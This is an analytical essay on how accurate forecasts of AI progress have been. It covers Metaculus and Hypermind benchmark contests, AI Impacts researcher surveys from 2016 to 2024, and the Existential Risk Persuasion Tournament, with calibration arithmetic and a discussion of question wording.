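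Taken together, the forecasts looked unbiased, because the true values fell about evenly across the percentiles. But when Prieto separated the questions by type, he found that the crowd tended to underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate computing power and paper counts. Benchmark results tended to fall high in the crowd's distributions, while the other two tended to fall low. The economic forecasts were also slightly too high, but chance could explain that.

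A hypothetical example shows how errors can cancel out like this. Suppose 20 benchmark results fall evenly between the 50th and 100th percentiles of the crowd's distributions, and 20 results about computing power fall evenly between the 0th and 50th. Each tenth of the combined histogram then contains four outcomes, so the histogram is flat even though every benchmark result is above the crowd's median. The average percentile is 50 overall, but 75 for benchmarks and 25 for computing power.

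The overall figure also depends on which questions the organisers asked. If 30 of the 40 questions had been about benchmarks, the same crowd making the same errors would have had an average percentile of 62.5 and looked too pessimistic about AI. The reassuring overall result is irrelevant to someone deciding when to build a harder test, who cares only about the benchmark forecasts.

The mix of questions may also explain why an earlier analysis of Metaculus' AI questions, from July 2021, had instead found weak signs that forecasters expected more progress than occurred. Eli Lifland, a forecaster near the top of several public rankings, cited that result when he discussed his own mistakes. In a reply to a reader of Lifland (2022), *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020–2022*, he warned against concluding too much from a few benchmarks where progress had been faster than expected.

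Prieto's results are consistent with AI doing surprisingly well on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lag. He had doubts about that reading because some of the other measures have little to do with AI. The TOP500 list, the source for one set of computing questions, ranks supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations. Some of the fastest don't have the graphics chips used to train AI models. Paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. Lifland, who was in 15th place, thought he had lost points in at least one round by ignoring this seasonal pattern. He felt the tournament mostly tested skill at continuing a trend and drawing a sensible probability curve around it.

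Questions like these are also hard to connect to a decision. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) sees this weakness in current forecasting generally.

### How accurate the tournament was

Prieto measured accuracy with a logarithmic score. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that does no better than spreading probability evenly over the relevant range scores 0. The crowd's mean score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 70% of the crowd's forecasts scored above 0. If both means use natural logarithms, as Metaculus' scoring rules do, the crowd typically gave the true value about twice the probability density that an even spread would have, compared with about nine times across the whole site.

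The gap is large, but the two sets of questions aren't directly comparable. When a question allows a very wide range of answers, a forecast that spreads probability evenly across that range is easy to beat. Some questions also stay open until the answer is nearly known, and Lifland guesses that this was true for many of his most accurate numerical forecasts. Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder, or that they may have attracted fewer or less careful forecasts despite the prize money.

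Choosing the forecasters may have helped more than paying them. In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus put a separate series of AI questions to some of its top forecasters and to AI safety experts. Their mean score was 1.766, but only 11 numerical questions in that series had resolved, far too few to be conclusive.

Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as questions took longer to resolve, but his test was weak. A stronger test with the same result would be good news for a funder who needs forecasts two or three years ahead. His 95% interval for the effect of time to resolution ran from −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. If the unit was a day, the data are compatible with a loss of 0.7 points for each extra year, which is as large as the average score. He was also comparing questions that resolved in under a year with questions that took about two years, since most of the longest questions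 can't have resolved by the time of his analysis.

The number of forecasters made no visible difference either. Each question had between 25 and 100, and Prieto thinks adding more people to a crowd that size would probably help very little.

When the crowd's median forecast was too high, the true value fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. For a calibrated crowd, the true value would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. The crowd's distributions were therefore often far too narrow below the median, and its largest errors were not near misses caused by a paper that came out just before the deadline.

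Prieto says that nobody else had thoroughly checked his analysis. Most of the forecasts also resolved before ChatGPT's release or very soon after it, so they provide little evidence of how well the same crowd would have forecast the following years.

### Steinhardt's contest on four benchmarks

The Hypermind contest was narrower and so is easier to learn from. It opened in August 2021, and forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH consists of hard high-school competition problems. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video. The fourth benchmark measures robustness on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, by testing whether a system still classifies them correctly after someone has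 altered them to fool it.

Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four years, with more money for later years. Two other questions, about computing power, brought the total to $30,000. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so an average forecaster could expect about $20 per answer.

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The crowd's central forecasts were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt, whose group had helped create the benchmark, wrote that progress this fast "just seems wild". Lifland also expected slower progress than the crowd did.

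The first results came in on 30 June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual | Difference (points) | Inside the crowd's 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | no |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | no |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | yes |
| Robust CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | yes |

The 2022 MATH score was almost as high as the crowd's forecast for 2025. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would have about a 5% chance of two or more results falling outside its 90% intervals. But MATH and MMLU both test language models, so the two misses weren't independent.

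Robustness was the only area where progress was slower than expected. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI systems were becoming capable faster than they were becoming safe. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from one benchmark and the result was within the crowd's interval.

Steinhardt thought machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, though he had no recorded forecasts to prove it. He based this on his own low expectations, his impression that most of his colleagues expected even less, and his memory of someone calling MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

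### What Minerva did

The MATH record came from Minerva, a language model that Google had trained further on mathematical and scientific text. Google announced it on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%.

Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, examined where the improvement came from. Google started from PaLM, one of its large general models, trained it on extra text about 5% as large as PaLM's original training set, and prompted it to write out its reasoning before answering. Google's tools for collecting web pages kept mathematical formulas, which earlier tools had often discarded. The largest version of the resulting model, Minerva, scored 7 points higher than one about a ninth of its size.

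A simple voting method added about another 17 points. The model attempted each problem many times, and its most common final answer was used. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers rarely match, while correct solutions all give the same answer.

If Google had waited one more day to release Minerva, the official 2022 score on MATH would have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly 6 points too high. Readers could have concluded that forecasters were too excited about AI. Only the 2022 result on MATH depended on that day, though. Minerva had also more than doubled the crowd's 21% forecast for 2023, a year early. The MMLU miss didn't depend on Minerva, because that record came from DeepMind's Chinchilla model, released in March.

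It is less clear whether a good forecaster should have predicted the jump. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that researchers had tried very few models and methods on MATH when the contest opened, so low scores were weak evidence of what was possible. Scores on LAMBADA, another language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. He thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, though he admitted he had the benefit of hindsight. Lifland agreed that he had paid too little attention to how quickly scores on new language benchmarks tend to rise. Models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, for example, in about a year and a half. He had also underestimated how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 made language models popular.

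### The second year

Steinhardt encouraged researchers to publish forecasts for the following year, and in July 2022 he published his own. He and his research group spent an hour making them. For MATH, they made the forecast in several ways and compared the results.

One approach was to estimate the chance of no significant progress. Steinhardt counted six record-setting language models since the start of 2019, and from that pace he estimated an 18% chance of none in the coming year. He guessed that papers specifically about mathematics appeared at a rate of 1.1 a year, which implied a 33% chance of none. Multiplying the two gives 6%, but the two outcomes were probably correlated, and the builders of a new model might not test it on MATH. He settled on 12%.

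Next he listed improvements that researchers could plausibly make to Minerva and estimated how many points each would add. His median estimate was a gain of 21 points if some large organisation tried, which would raise the score to 71%. He also extended a straight line through the earlier scores, which gave about 85%, but progress on a new benchmark usually slows after a big jump. Assuming 60% of the earlier pace also gave 71%.

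His median was therefore 71%. He then saw that Metaculus' median was 74% and raised his to 73%, with a 10th percentile of 55% and a 90th percentile of 90%.

The MMLU forecast relied partly on a neat piece of arithmetic. Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5%, but Minerva was much better on the science and mathematics subjects, at 75.0% against 54.9%. Those made up 19 of the 57 subjects, so a single model that matched the better of the two everywhere would score

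67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

Steinhardt thought there was a 65% chance that somebody would build such a model within the year. He also expected further improvements, and chose a median of 82%. Hypermind's median at the time was 72.5%, below what combining two existing models would achieve, and he wrote that it seemed too low.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's median, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
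| Metaculus' median, July 2022 | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Hypermind's median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Best score, 30 June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Both results came from GPT-4, OpenAI's new model at the time, which OpenAI researchers had trained further for the MATH test. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had, and that Hypermind had done worst. He gave Hypermind's crowd credit for MATH, where its distribution was narrower than his and still included the result. The MMLU result was far outside the crowd's distribution for the second year running, even though the crowd had a month longer to forecast and could have read his post.

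Steinhardt's success wasn't fully independent of Metaculus', because he had adjusted one of his forecasts towards its median. He also notes that two questions are a very small sample. The second year was probably easier to forecast. Minerva was widely known by July 2022, and the best MATH score then rose by 19 points, compared with 43 the year before. Neither he nor Metaculus had to foresee another jump that large, so their good results don't show that they would have predicted the first one.

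### Whether the reasons were right

A forecaster can reach the right number through mistakes that cancel out. Since Steinhardt had published his reasoning in advance, he could check it against what happened. For MATH, he compared the improvements he had listed with his best guess at what had raised the score:

| Source of improvement | Expected in 2022 (points) | Estimated afterwards (points) |
|---|---|---|
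| A better method than majority voting | 8, perhaps up to 25 | about 10, but it didn't count |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| More training on mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
| A better balance of model size and training data | 4 | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More training data overall | not listed | 2 |

The estimates that count add up to 18 points, close to the actual gain of 19.3. Most of the sources he expected to contribute did, by roughly as much as he had predicted.

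He had made two clear mistakes. He forgot that companies usually train larger models on more data, and he didn't consider that a new record-holder might be worse than the old one in some respects. OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4 on about 1.5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of specialised mathematical data, whereas he had expected more than the 26 billion used for Minerva.

The 8 points for better reasoning came from additional training, whereas Steinhardt had been thinking of better prompts for a finished model. The researchers had the model write solutions to practice problems, kept those with correct final answers, and trained the model on them. They only wanted its solutions to have a consistent format, but Steinhardt suspects that the training also raised accuracy, because a similar method had raised scores on GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems, from 74% to 82%.

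The same OpenAI paper described a better voting method that added about 10 points, but its training used data that the question's rules didn't allow. Had that result counted, the score would have been close to 80%, still well inside Steinhardt's range but above his median instead of below it.

His reasoning on MMLU held up better. He had expected general improvements in language models to matter more than work aimed at the test, and GPT-4 set the MMLU record without special training, with five example questions in the prompt. He had also expected people to use better step-by-step prompting. Such methods existed, but nobody had formally published an MMLU result using them.

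Most forecasters don't attempt a check this demanding, but he graded his own forecasts. OpenAI hadn't published how it trained GPT-4, so the points in the right-hand column are informed guesses, and a generous grader could easily move a few to another row. He was wrong about mathematical training data, and that comparison is firmer because both papers gave figures.

### Explanations for Hypermind's misses

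Forecasters have blamed the website for some of the errors. Hypermind limited how wide a distribution people could enter, and Lifland complained about this when he made his forecasts in 2021. He later thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the first MMLU result without the limit. But he hadn't reached the limit on MATH, and was 90% sure that the result of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even without it.

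Steinhardt had another reason to doubt that the website explained everything. He had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. They used software without the website's limits. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

That also counts against low pay as the main cause. Twenty dollars doesn't buy many hours of research, but Steinhardt paid Samotsvety a high hourly rate, and they still expected much slower progress. Lifland pointed out that the prizes also gave people little reason to share what they knew, because they were competing for a fixed pool of money. He posted his reasoning anyway, but few others did.

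Effort may matter more for experts. After the first year, Steinhardt believed that researchers were worse forecasters than Hypermind's crowd. After the second year, having seen some of them do better, he suspected that his earlier impression came from casual hallway conversations. People think harder when they have to write down a number and may win something for it. But researchers who volunteer to forecast may already be better at it, so his comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to effort.

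A participant in the contest suggested that Hypermind's display of current scores had pulled less informed forecasters' predictions towards those scores. The MMLU forecast for 2023 fits this idea because it was only 5 points above the existing record, though the MATH forecast, at 14 points above, fits less well. An organiser could test the idea by showing the current score to a random half of the forecasters, but nobody seems to have tried.

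The same participant asked whether the 2023 figures included old forecasts that people had never updated, but got no answer. Old forecasts can't have dominated on MATH, because the crowd's median had risen from 21% to 64.1%. They could have had a larger effect on MMLU, where any forecast below 67.5% had become impossible in March 2022. A minority of people who never corrected such forecasts would have pulled the combined forecast down.

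### Forecasters who already know the answer

This participant had learned GPT-4's MMLU result many months before the public and had therefore not forecast on that question. Another reader objected that prediction markets should encourage people with inside information to take part, because they make the forecasts more accurate. A third replied that OpenAI's employees and outside testers have promised to keep its secrets, and that breaking this promise wrongs the company, regardless of the effect on the market.

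An insider's forecast would help someone who needs the best available estimate of next spring's score, but it would also make the crowd's record a misleading measure of how well people can predict AI progress, because the record would partly reflect leaked results. A crowd that looked excellent six months ahead because of leaks could be no better than any other at forecasting three years ahead, because those results don't exist yet.

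If insiders stay out, the crowd relies on public results, which may be months behind what companies have achieved. Forecasters can partly correct for this by allowing for the chance that a company has already set the next record but not published it. The correction is larger for questions that resolve soon, because an unpublished result could account for much of the progress the public sees over the next six months.

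### The 2024 and 2025 rounds

Steinhardt looked forward to another round of results in 2024, but nobody seems to have published scores for the last two rounds. (The Forecasting Research Institute did grade a separate 2022 tournament that asked about MATH and MMLU, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.) The crowd's 2021 forecasts for MATH, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, were nevertheless too low, because GPT-4 had passed both by June 2023 and the best score on a fixed benchmark can't fall.

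Forecasts made after Minerva were much higher. In July 2022, Metaculus' median forecasts for MATH were 83% for 2024 and 88% for 2025, and for MMLU they were 88% and 93%. Soon after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs scored 84.3% on MATH. If that result counted, the 2024 forecast was already too low. Critics of counting it argued that running code makes many competition problems far easier, since a program can try a thousand possible answers, and that human contestants can't use calculators. Others thought the score should reflect whatever an AI system can do with its normal tools, and Metaculus' question didn't clearly exclude tools.

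MMLU no longer distinguishes the best systems from one another. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) cites scores above 90% on MMLU as a reason for introducing Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of 2,500 questions. When Steinhardt's contest opened, its forecasters expected the best MMLU score a year later to be 57.1%.

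## Forecasts made three or more years ahead

A funder planning a three-year research programme needs forecasts that stay accurate for at least that long, but few forecasts of AI progress are old enough to check. The main exceptions come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers about the future of AI since 2016. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran in 2022, provides further evidence. Some of its questions extend to 2100, but all those answered so far resolved in under three years.

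The researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast well on average. In 2022, surveyed researchers and tournament participants expected language models to improve much more slowly than the models did.

### Four surveys of researchers

For each survey, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts email people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. They ask when AI will reach several dozen milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay, and when it will reach two much larger ones. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans. The table gives the year in which the respondents' combined forecast for each of these two larger milestones reaches a 50%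 probability.

| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes almost all of its questions as identical to those in the 2016 survey. Another team ran a follow-up in 2019, but it reworded many questions and changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so most of its answers are hard to compare with those from the other surveys.

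The respondents have changed much more. The writer Scott Alexander notes in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) that only 45 of the 740 or so researchers who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016. AI Impacts later widened its invitations from two conferences to six venues. A shift in forecasts from one survey to the next therefore reflects both changes of opinion and changes in who answered.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The research team thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues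 where the team found the names. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite worry, that people who choose AI as a career may be unusually optimistic about what it can do. Nobody knows how far these biases offset each other.

Publication delays can also make survey forecasts out of date. Between 2016 and the end of 2024, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18, which put the expected date at 2042. That forecast is from the newest survey available in late 2026, but the respondents made it before seeing any of the models of 2025 and 2026.

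### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses two forms of question. Some researchers name the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, while others give the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled opinion should give consistent answers to both forms. For example, a researcher who names 2030 as the 50% year should also give a 50% chance when asked about 2030.

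In practice, the phrasing of the question matters a good deal. Alexander gives an example from 2016 about a milestone in classifying images. When Grace asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance of reaching it, the typical answer was 2020. When she asked for the chance of reaching it by 2026, the typical answer was 50%. The date with a 50% chance therefore differed by six years depending on the question.

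AI Impacts turns the answers into one date by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers, so that every year has a probability, and then averaging the curves. Tom Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

The fitting matters most for distant milestones. Suppose a researcher gives a milestone a 20% chance of happening within 40 years. That answer doesn't say when the chance will reach 50%, so the shape of the curve has to supply the date. If the chance of success is the same each year, the chance reaches 50% after

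40 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 = 124 years.

If the yearly chance starts near zero and rises steadily, it takes only

40 × √(ln 0.5 / ln 0.8) = 70 years.

The researcher's other two answers narrow the choice of curve but don't determine it. Dates such as 2116 or 2164 therefore depend on the statistician's choice of curve as well as the researchers' answers.

Averaging can also hide disagreement. If one researcher gives a milestone a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%. A planner might then take 2040 as the experts' best guess, although one researcher thinks the milestone will probably be reached by then and the other thinks it probably won't.

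The largest gap is between forecasts for the two definitions of human-level AI. A machine that can do every task can do the tasks in every occupation, so full automation should be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. In 2016, the researchers nevertheless forecast full automation 77 years after high-level machine intelligence, and in December 2024 the gap was still 56 years. The occupation question followed a list of questions about particular jobs, which may have made people think about practical obstacles. According to Portfolio, the research team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

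Alexander suspects that most respondents had no settled opinion. Many had built a new vision program or taught robot arms to assemble cars, and they may never have thought about human-level AI in those terms. They had to make up an answer on the spot, and small changes in the question's wording can easily change such an answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found an even larger effect when it surveyed the public about extinction. According to a reader's comment on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers. He expected it to be smaller among experts, who mostly had opinions already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but FRI hadn't tested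 either group.

Wording probably has less influence on forecasts of next year's best score on a named benchmark, because people can start from the current score and recent gains. They have no such starting point when estimating a date for human-level AI. The surveys are of little help for decisions that depend on whether that date is closer to 2042 or 2098.

### How the 2016 milestones turned out

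The 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones are easier to check. In 2023, Alexander compared the researchers' median date for each milestone with the year in which AI first reached it. He counted six that arrived earlier than expected and six that were late, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". Only one milestone, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, was late enough to miss the date by which the researchers had been 90% sure AI would reach it.

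His table allows a closer look:

| Median date given in 2016 | Milestones | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | 11 | 5 reached within a year of the date, 6 not reached |
| 2024 or 2025 | 2 | neither reached |
| 2026 | 15 | 6 reached, 9 not reached |
| 2036 or later | 4 | none reached |

If the group was calibrated, slightly more than half of the first 11 and slightly less than half of the 15 dated 2026 should have happened by 2023. The actual counts were 5 and 6, so the group was about right on average.

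The individual errors were still large enough to disrupt a schedule. The six milestones that AI reached early included transcribing speech in various accents as well as a human, writing simple Python programs, and answering open-ended questions. The researchers had expected all six to take ten years, but they took five or six. A team that had planned to finish a test of these abilities in 2026 would have been four or five years late. AI still hadn't matched the best human StarCraft players or folded laundry as well as humans, which the researchers had expected by 2020 and 2021 respectively.

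According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, progress in games and robotics was slower than the researchers expected, while progress in language, including programming, was faster. Milestones reached earlier than forecast offset those reached later in the total, much as benchmark scores and paper counts offset each other in the Metaculus tournament. But for a company concerned about what language models can do, overestimating progress on robotic tasks such as laundry does not make up for underestimating progress in language.

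The researchers' forecasts also differed little between milestones. Nearly half of the milestones got a median date of exactly 2026, which was ten years away. The median researcher expected AI to assemble any Lego set in the same year that it wrote a sorting program in Python. AI wrote the program in 2021 but still couldn't do the Lego task by 2023. Ten years was a reasonable guess for the tasks as a group, but a funder couldn't use it to decide which to prepare for first.

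The grading is uncertain, and Alexander calls it subjective. He counted translation at the level of a fluent amateur as late, along with telephone banking, which doesn't fit the pattern of fast progress in language. Another judge in 2023 might reasonably have decided that a language model met the translation milestone. Alexander's tables for the 2016 and 2022 surveys also differ on two milestones, matching humans at transcribing speech and learning to build a three-dimensional model from a video. Only one of the tables marks these as achieved. If neither had been achieved, the number of early arrivals falls from six to four.

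Questions about benchmarks with fixed rules are less ambiguous than questions about loosely described tasks. A score of 50.3% on MATH is either above a threshold or below it, but whether an AI can "write an essay for a high school history class" depends on the class and the marker. However, a benchmark covers less of what people want to know, and one written in 2016 would probably have saturated long before 2026.

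### Why the 2022 survey did so much worse

AI Impacts repeated the survey between June and August 2022. When Alexander graded it the following year, AI had reached nine of the 32 milestones, all earlier than the researchers' median date. Eight of the nine came before the date by which the researchers had given AI a 10% chance of reaching them.

AI had already done three of the nine tasks before the survey began. In 2019, an AI called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion. Grace kept the poker question so that the two surveys would match, and the surveyed researchers predicted success in 2027. They also predicted that AI would write simple Python programs and sort images of unfamiliar objects into groups in 2025, though it had done both in 2021. The researchers may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already achieved, and so interpreted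 the tasks as harder than they were.

That excuse doesn't apply to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. Grace's judges ruled that it met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The one they expected to take ten years was giving good answers to questions that have no definite correct answer.

The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds, so no milestone could be late when the forecasts were graded in 2023. That all nine were early is therefore much weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems. A better test is how many milestones arrived before their 10% dates, the dates by which respondents gave them a 10% chance of being met. Excluding the three milestones that had already been met, about three of the remaining 29 should eventually arrive that early if the forecasts were well calibrated,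 but at least five did so within a year.

Even five is closer to three than it looks, because a single product reached all five, and events with a common cause are much weaker evidence than independent ones. The survey is good evidence that researchers failed to foresee ChatGPT, but nobody could know in 2023 whether they were equally wrong about robots or video games.

A stronger criticism is that the researchers predicted the order of the milestones poorly. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the method. In 2022, they expected AI to master Angry Birds before any other task, but it was still unsolved when Alexander graded the forecasts.

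The contrast with 2016 needs explaining because Grace used the same questions and surveyed authors from the same two conferences. Alexander suggests that people may have been choosing a waiting time based on how hard each task sounded, rather than forecasting a date. If researchers always say that tasks that sound moderately hard are five to ten years away, they will look accurate when asked five to ten years before AI can do them, but far too pessimistic when asked in the final months.

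This can be tested with the two surveys. Researchers who were forecasting a date and had learned nothing new should have given the same dates in 2022 as in 2016, while those who were only choosing a waiting time should have given dates six years later. The median change was three years later, halfway between the two. Some of that could be a response to evidence, since several games and robotics milestones had slipped. But the researchers also postponed language tasks that AI could almost do, which is hard to justify on the evidence available in the summer of 2022.

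On this account, the good record of 2016 was partly luck. Finding out how much would take several more surveys, graded after equal intervals. The next chance to grade one comes in 2028. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports forecasts from the October 2023 survey that give at least a 50% chance that by then AI will be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners can't tell from a popular musician's new work, and download and fine-tune a language model without help.

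### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament required much more effort from participants than a survey. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked through four stages, first alone and then with others, and could win money for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The size of each group is uncertain because *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while a later account from the Institute reverses the two numbers.

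By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published a report on them in September 2025 and summarised it in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the resolved questions concerned AI tests. Three were about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text. The fourth was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group had given to each outcome.

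| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Google had announced Minerva's jump on MATH near the start of the tournament, so participants had four months to take it into account. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

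The differences between the groups' forecasts could have changed decisions. Suppose a company planned to prepare for an AI with Olympiad-level mathematics if the chance of one arriving by mid-2025 was above 5%. It would have prepared if it had used the experts' forecast of 8.6%, but not if it had used the superforecasters' 2.3%. With a threshold of 20%, like that of the company in the earlier example, it would not have prepared under either forecast.

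Participants also expected low spending on training, which may help explain their caution, since it gave them reason to expect slower progress on benchmarks. According to Planned Obsolescence, both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. The blog's author, writing in 2023, expected a run costing over $1 billion by 2025. Readers who checked the details found that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters had raised theirs slightly. If the final figures prove too low, the discussion will have made the experts' forecast worse.

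### Whether superforecasters are worse at forecasting AI

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions in the table, but this is weak evidence that superforecasters are bad at forecasting AI or that funders should ask experts instead. Four questions is a small sample, and the same advances in language models contributed to all four outcomes.

The size of the evidence depends on how closely the outcomes were linked. If the four were independent, someone who believed the superforecasters' numbers would have given all four together a probability of

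0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003.

The same calculation with the experts' numbers gives 0.002, which is 65 times as high. If the four outcomes were independent, the results strongly favour the experts. But if all four depended on one underlying advance and would have happened together or not at all, the joint probability can't be higher than that of the least likely outcome. The two probabilities to compare are then 8.6% and 2.3%, a ratio of less than four. The true ratio probably lies between 65 and this lower figure, and a ratio near the lower end would be weak grounds for changing whom to consult.

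The experts may also have been unusual. A reader commenting on FRI's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quoted FRI's figure that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that community already took rapid AI progress seriously. The experts' better forecasts might therefore reflect a view common in their circle rather than knowledge of machine learning, and a panel of ordinary AI researchers might not have done as well. Most researchers in AI Impacts' survey that summer hadn't foreseen ChatGPT.

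The experts' forecasts were also too low. They gave an average chance of about one in four to results that happened, which was better than one in ten. The Olympiad result badly surprised both groups.

### Equal accuracy over all 38 questions

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, and FRI found no statistically significant difference. This overall result is compatible with the experts having been clearly more accurate on the AI questions.

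Squared errors show how. On the four AI outcomes, the superforecasters' average squared error was 0.82, and the experts' was 0.58. That puts the superforecasters 0.94 points behind in total. To catch up over the other 34 questions, they needed to do better by only about 0.03 on each. They would gain that much by saying 10% instead of 20% about events that then didn't happen. (FRI used its own standardised measure of accuracy, so these figures only illustrate how small leads can offset a few large losses.)

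The superforecasters gained some of that advantage on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

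The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. General scepticism about new technology would explain the superforecasters' record without any particular weakness in forecasting AI. It would also mean that their overall score depended on how many questions FRI asked about each technology.

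FRI also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The typical expert and the typical superforecaster failed to beat either rule. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change is almost always right when the question is whether a rare disaster will occur in the next two years, but it would have been useless on MATH, where the best score had just risen by more than 40 points. The rules' good overall record is therefore no reason to trust them on AI benchmarks.

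The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. This improvement gave weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. On the AI questions, both groups' forecasts leaned in the same direction, so taking the median could correct much less.

The participants outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Among 100 participants, the typical member of the public would have ranked about 97th. So training, knowledge or effort made a large difference, even though individual participants didn't outperform two rules that anyone could apply in a few minutes.

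### Near-term accuracy and views on long-run risk

FRI had hoped that near-term questions would show whose judgement to trust about the distant future, on which experts and superforecasters disagreed widely. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction by then, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most about AI. Researchers expressed similar concern in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. According to Portfolio, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human power.

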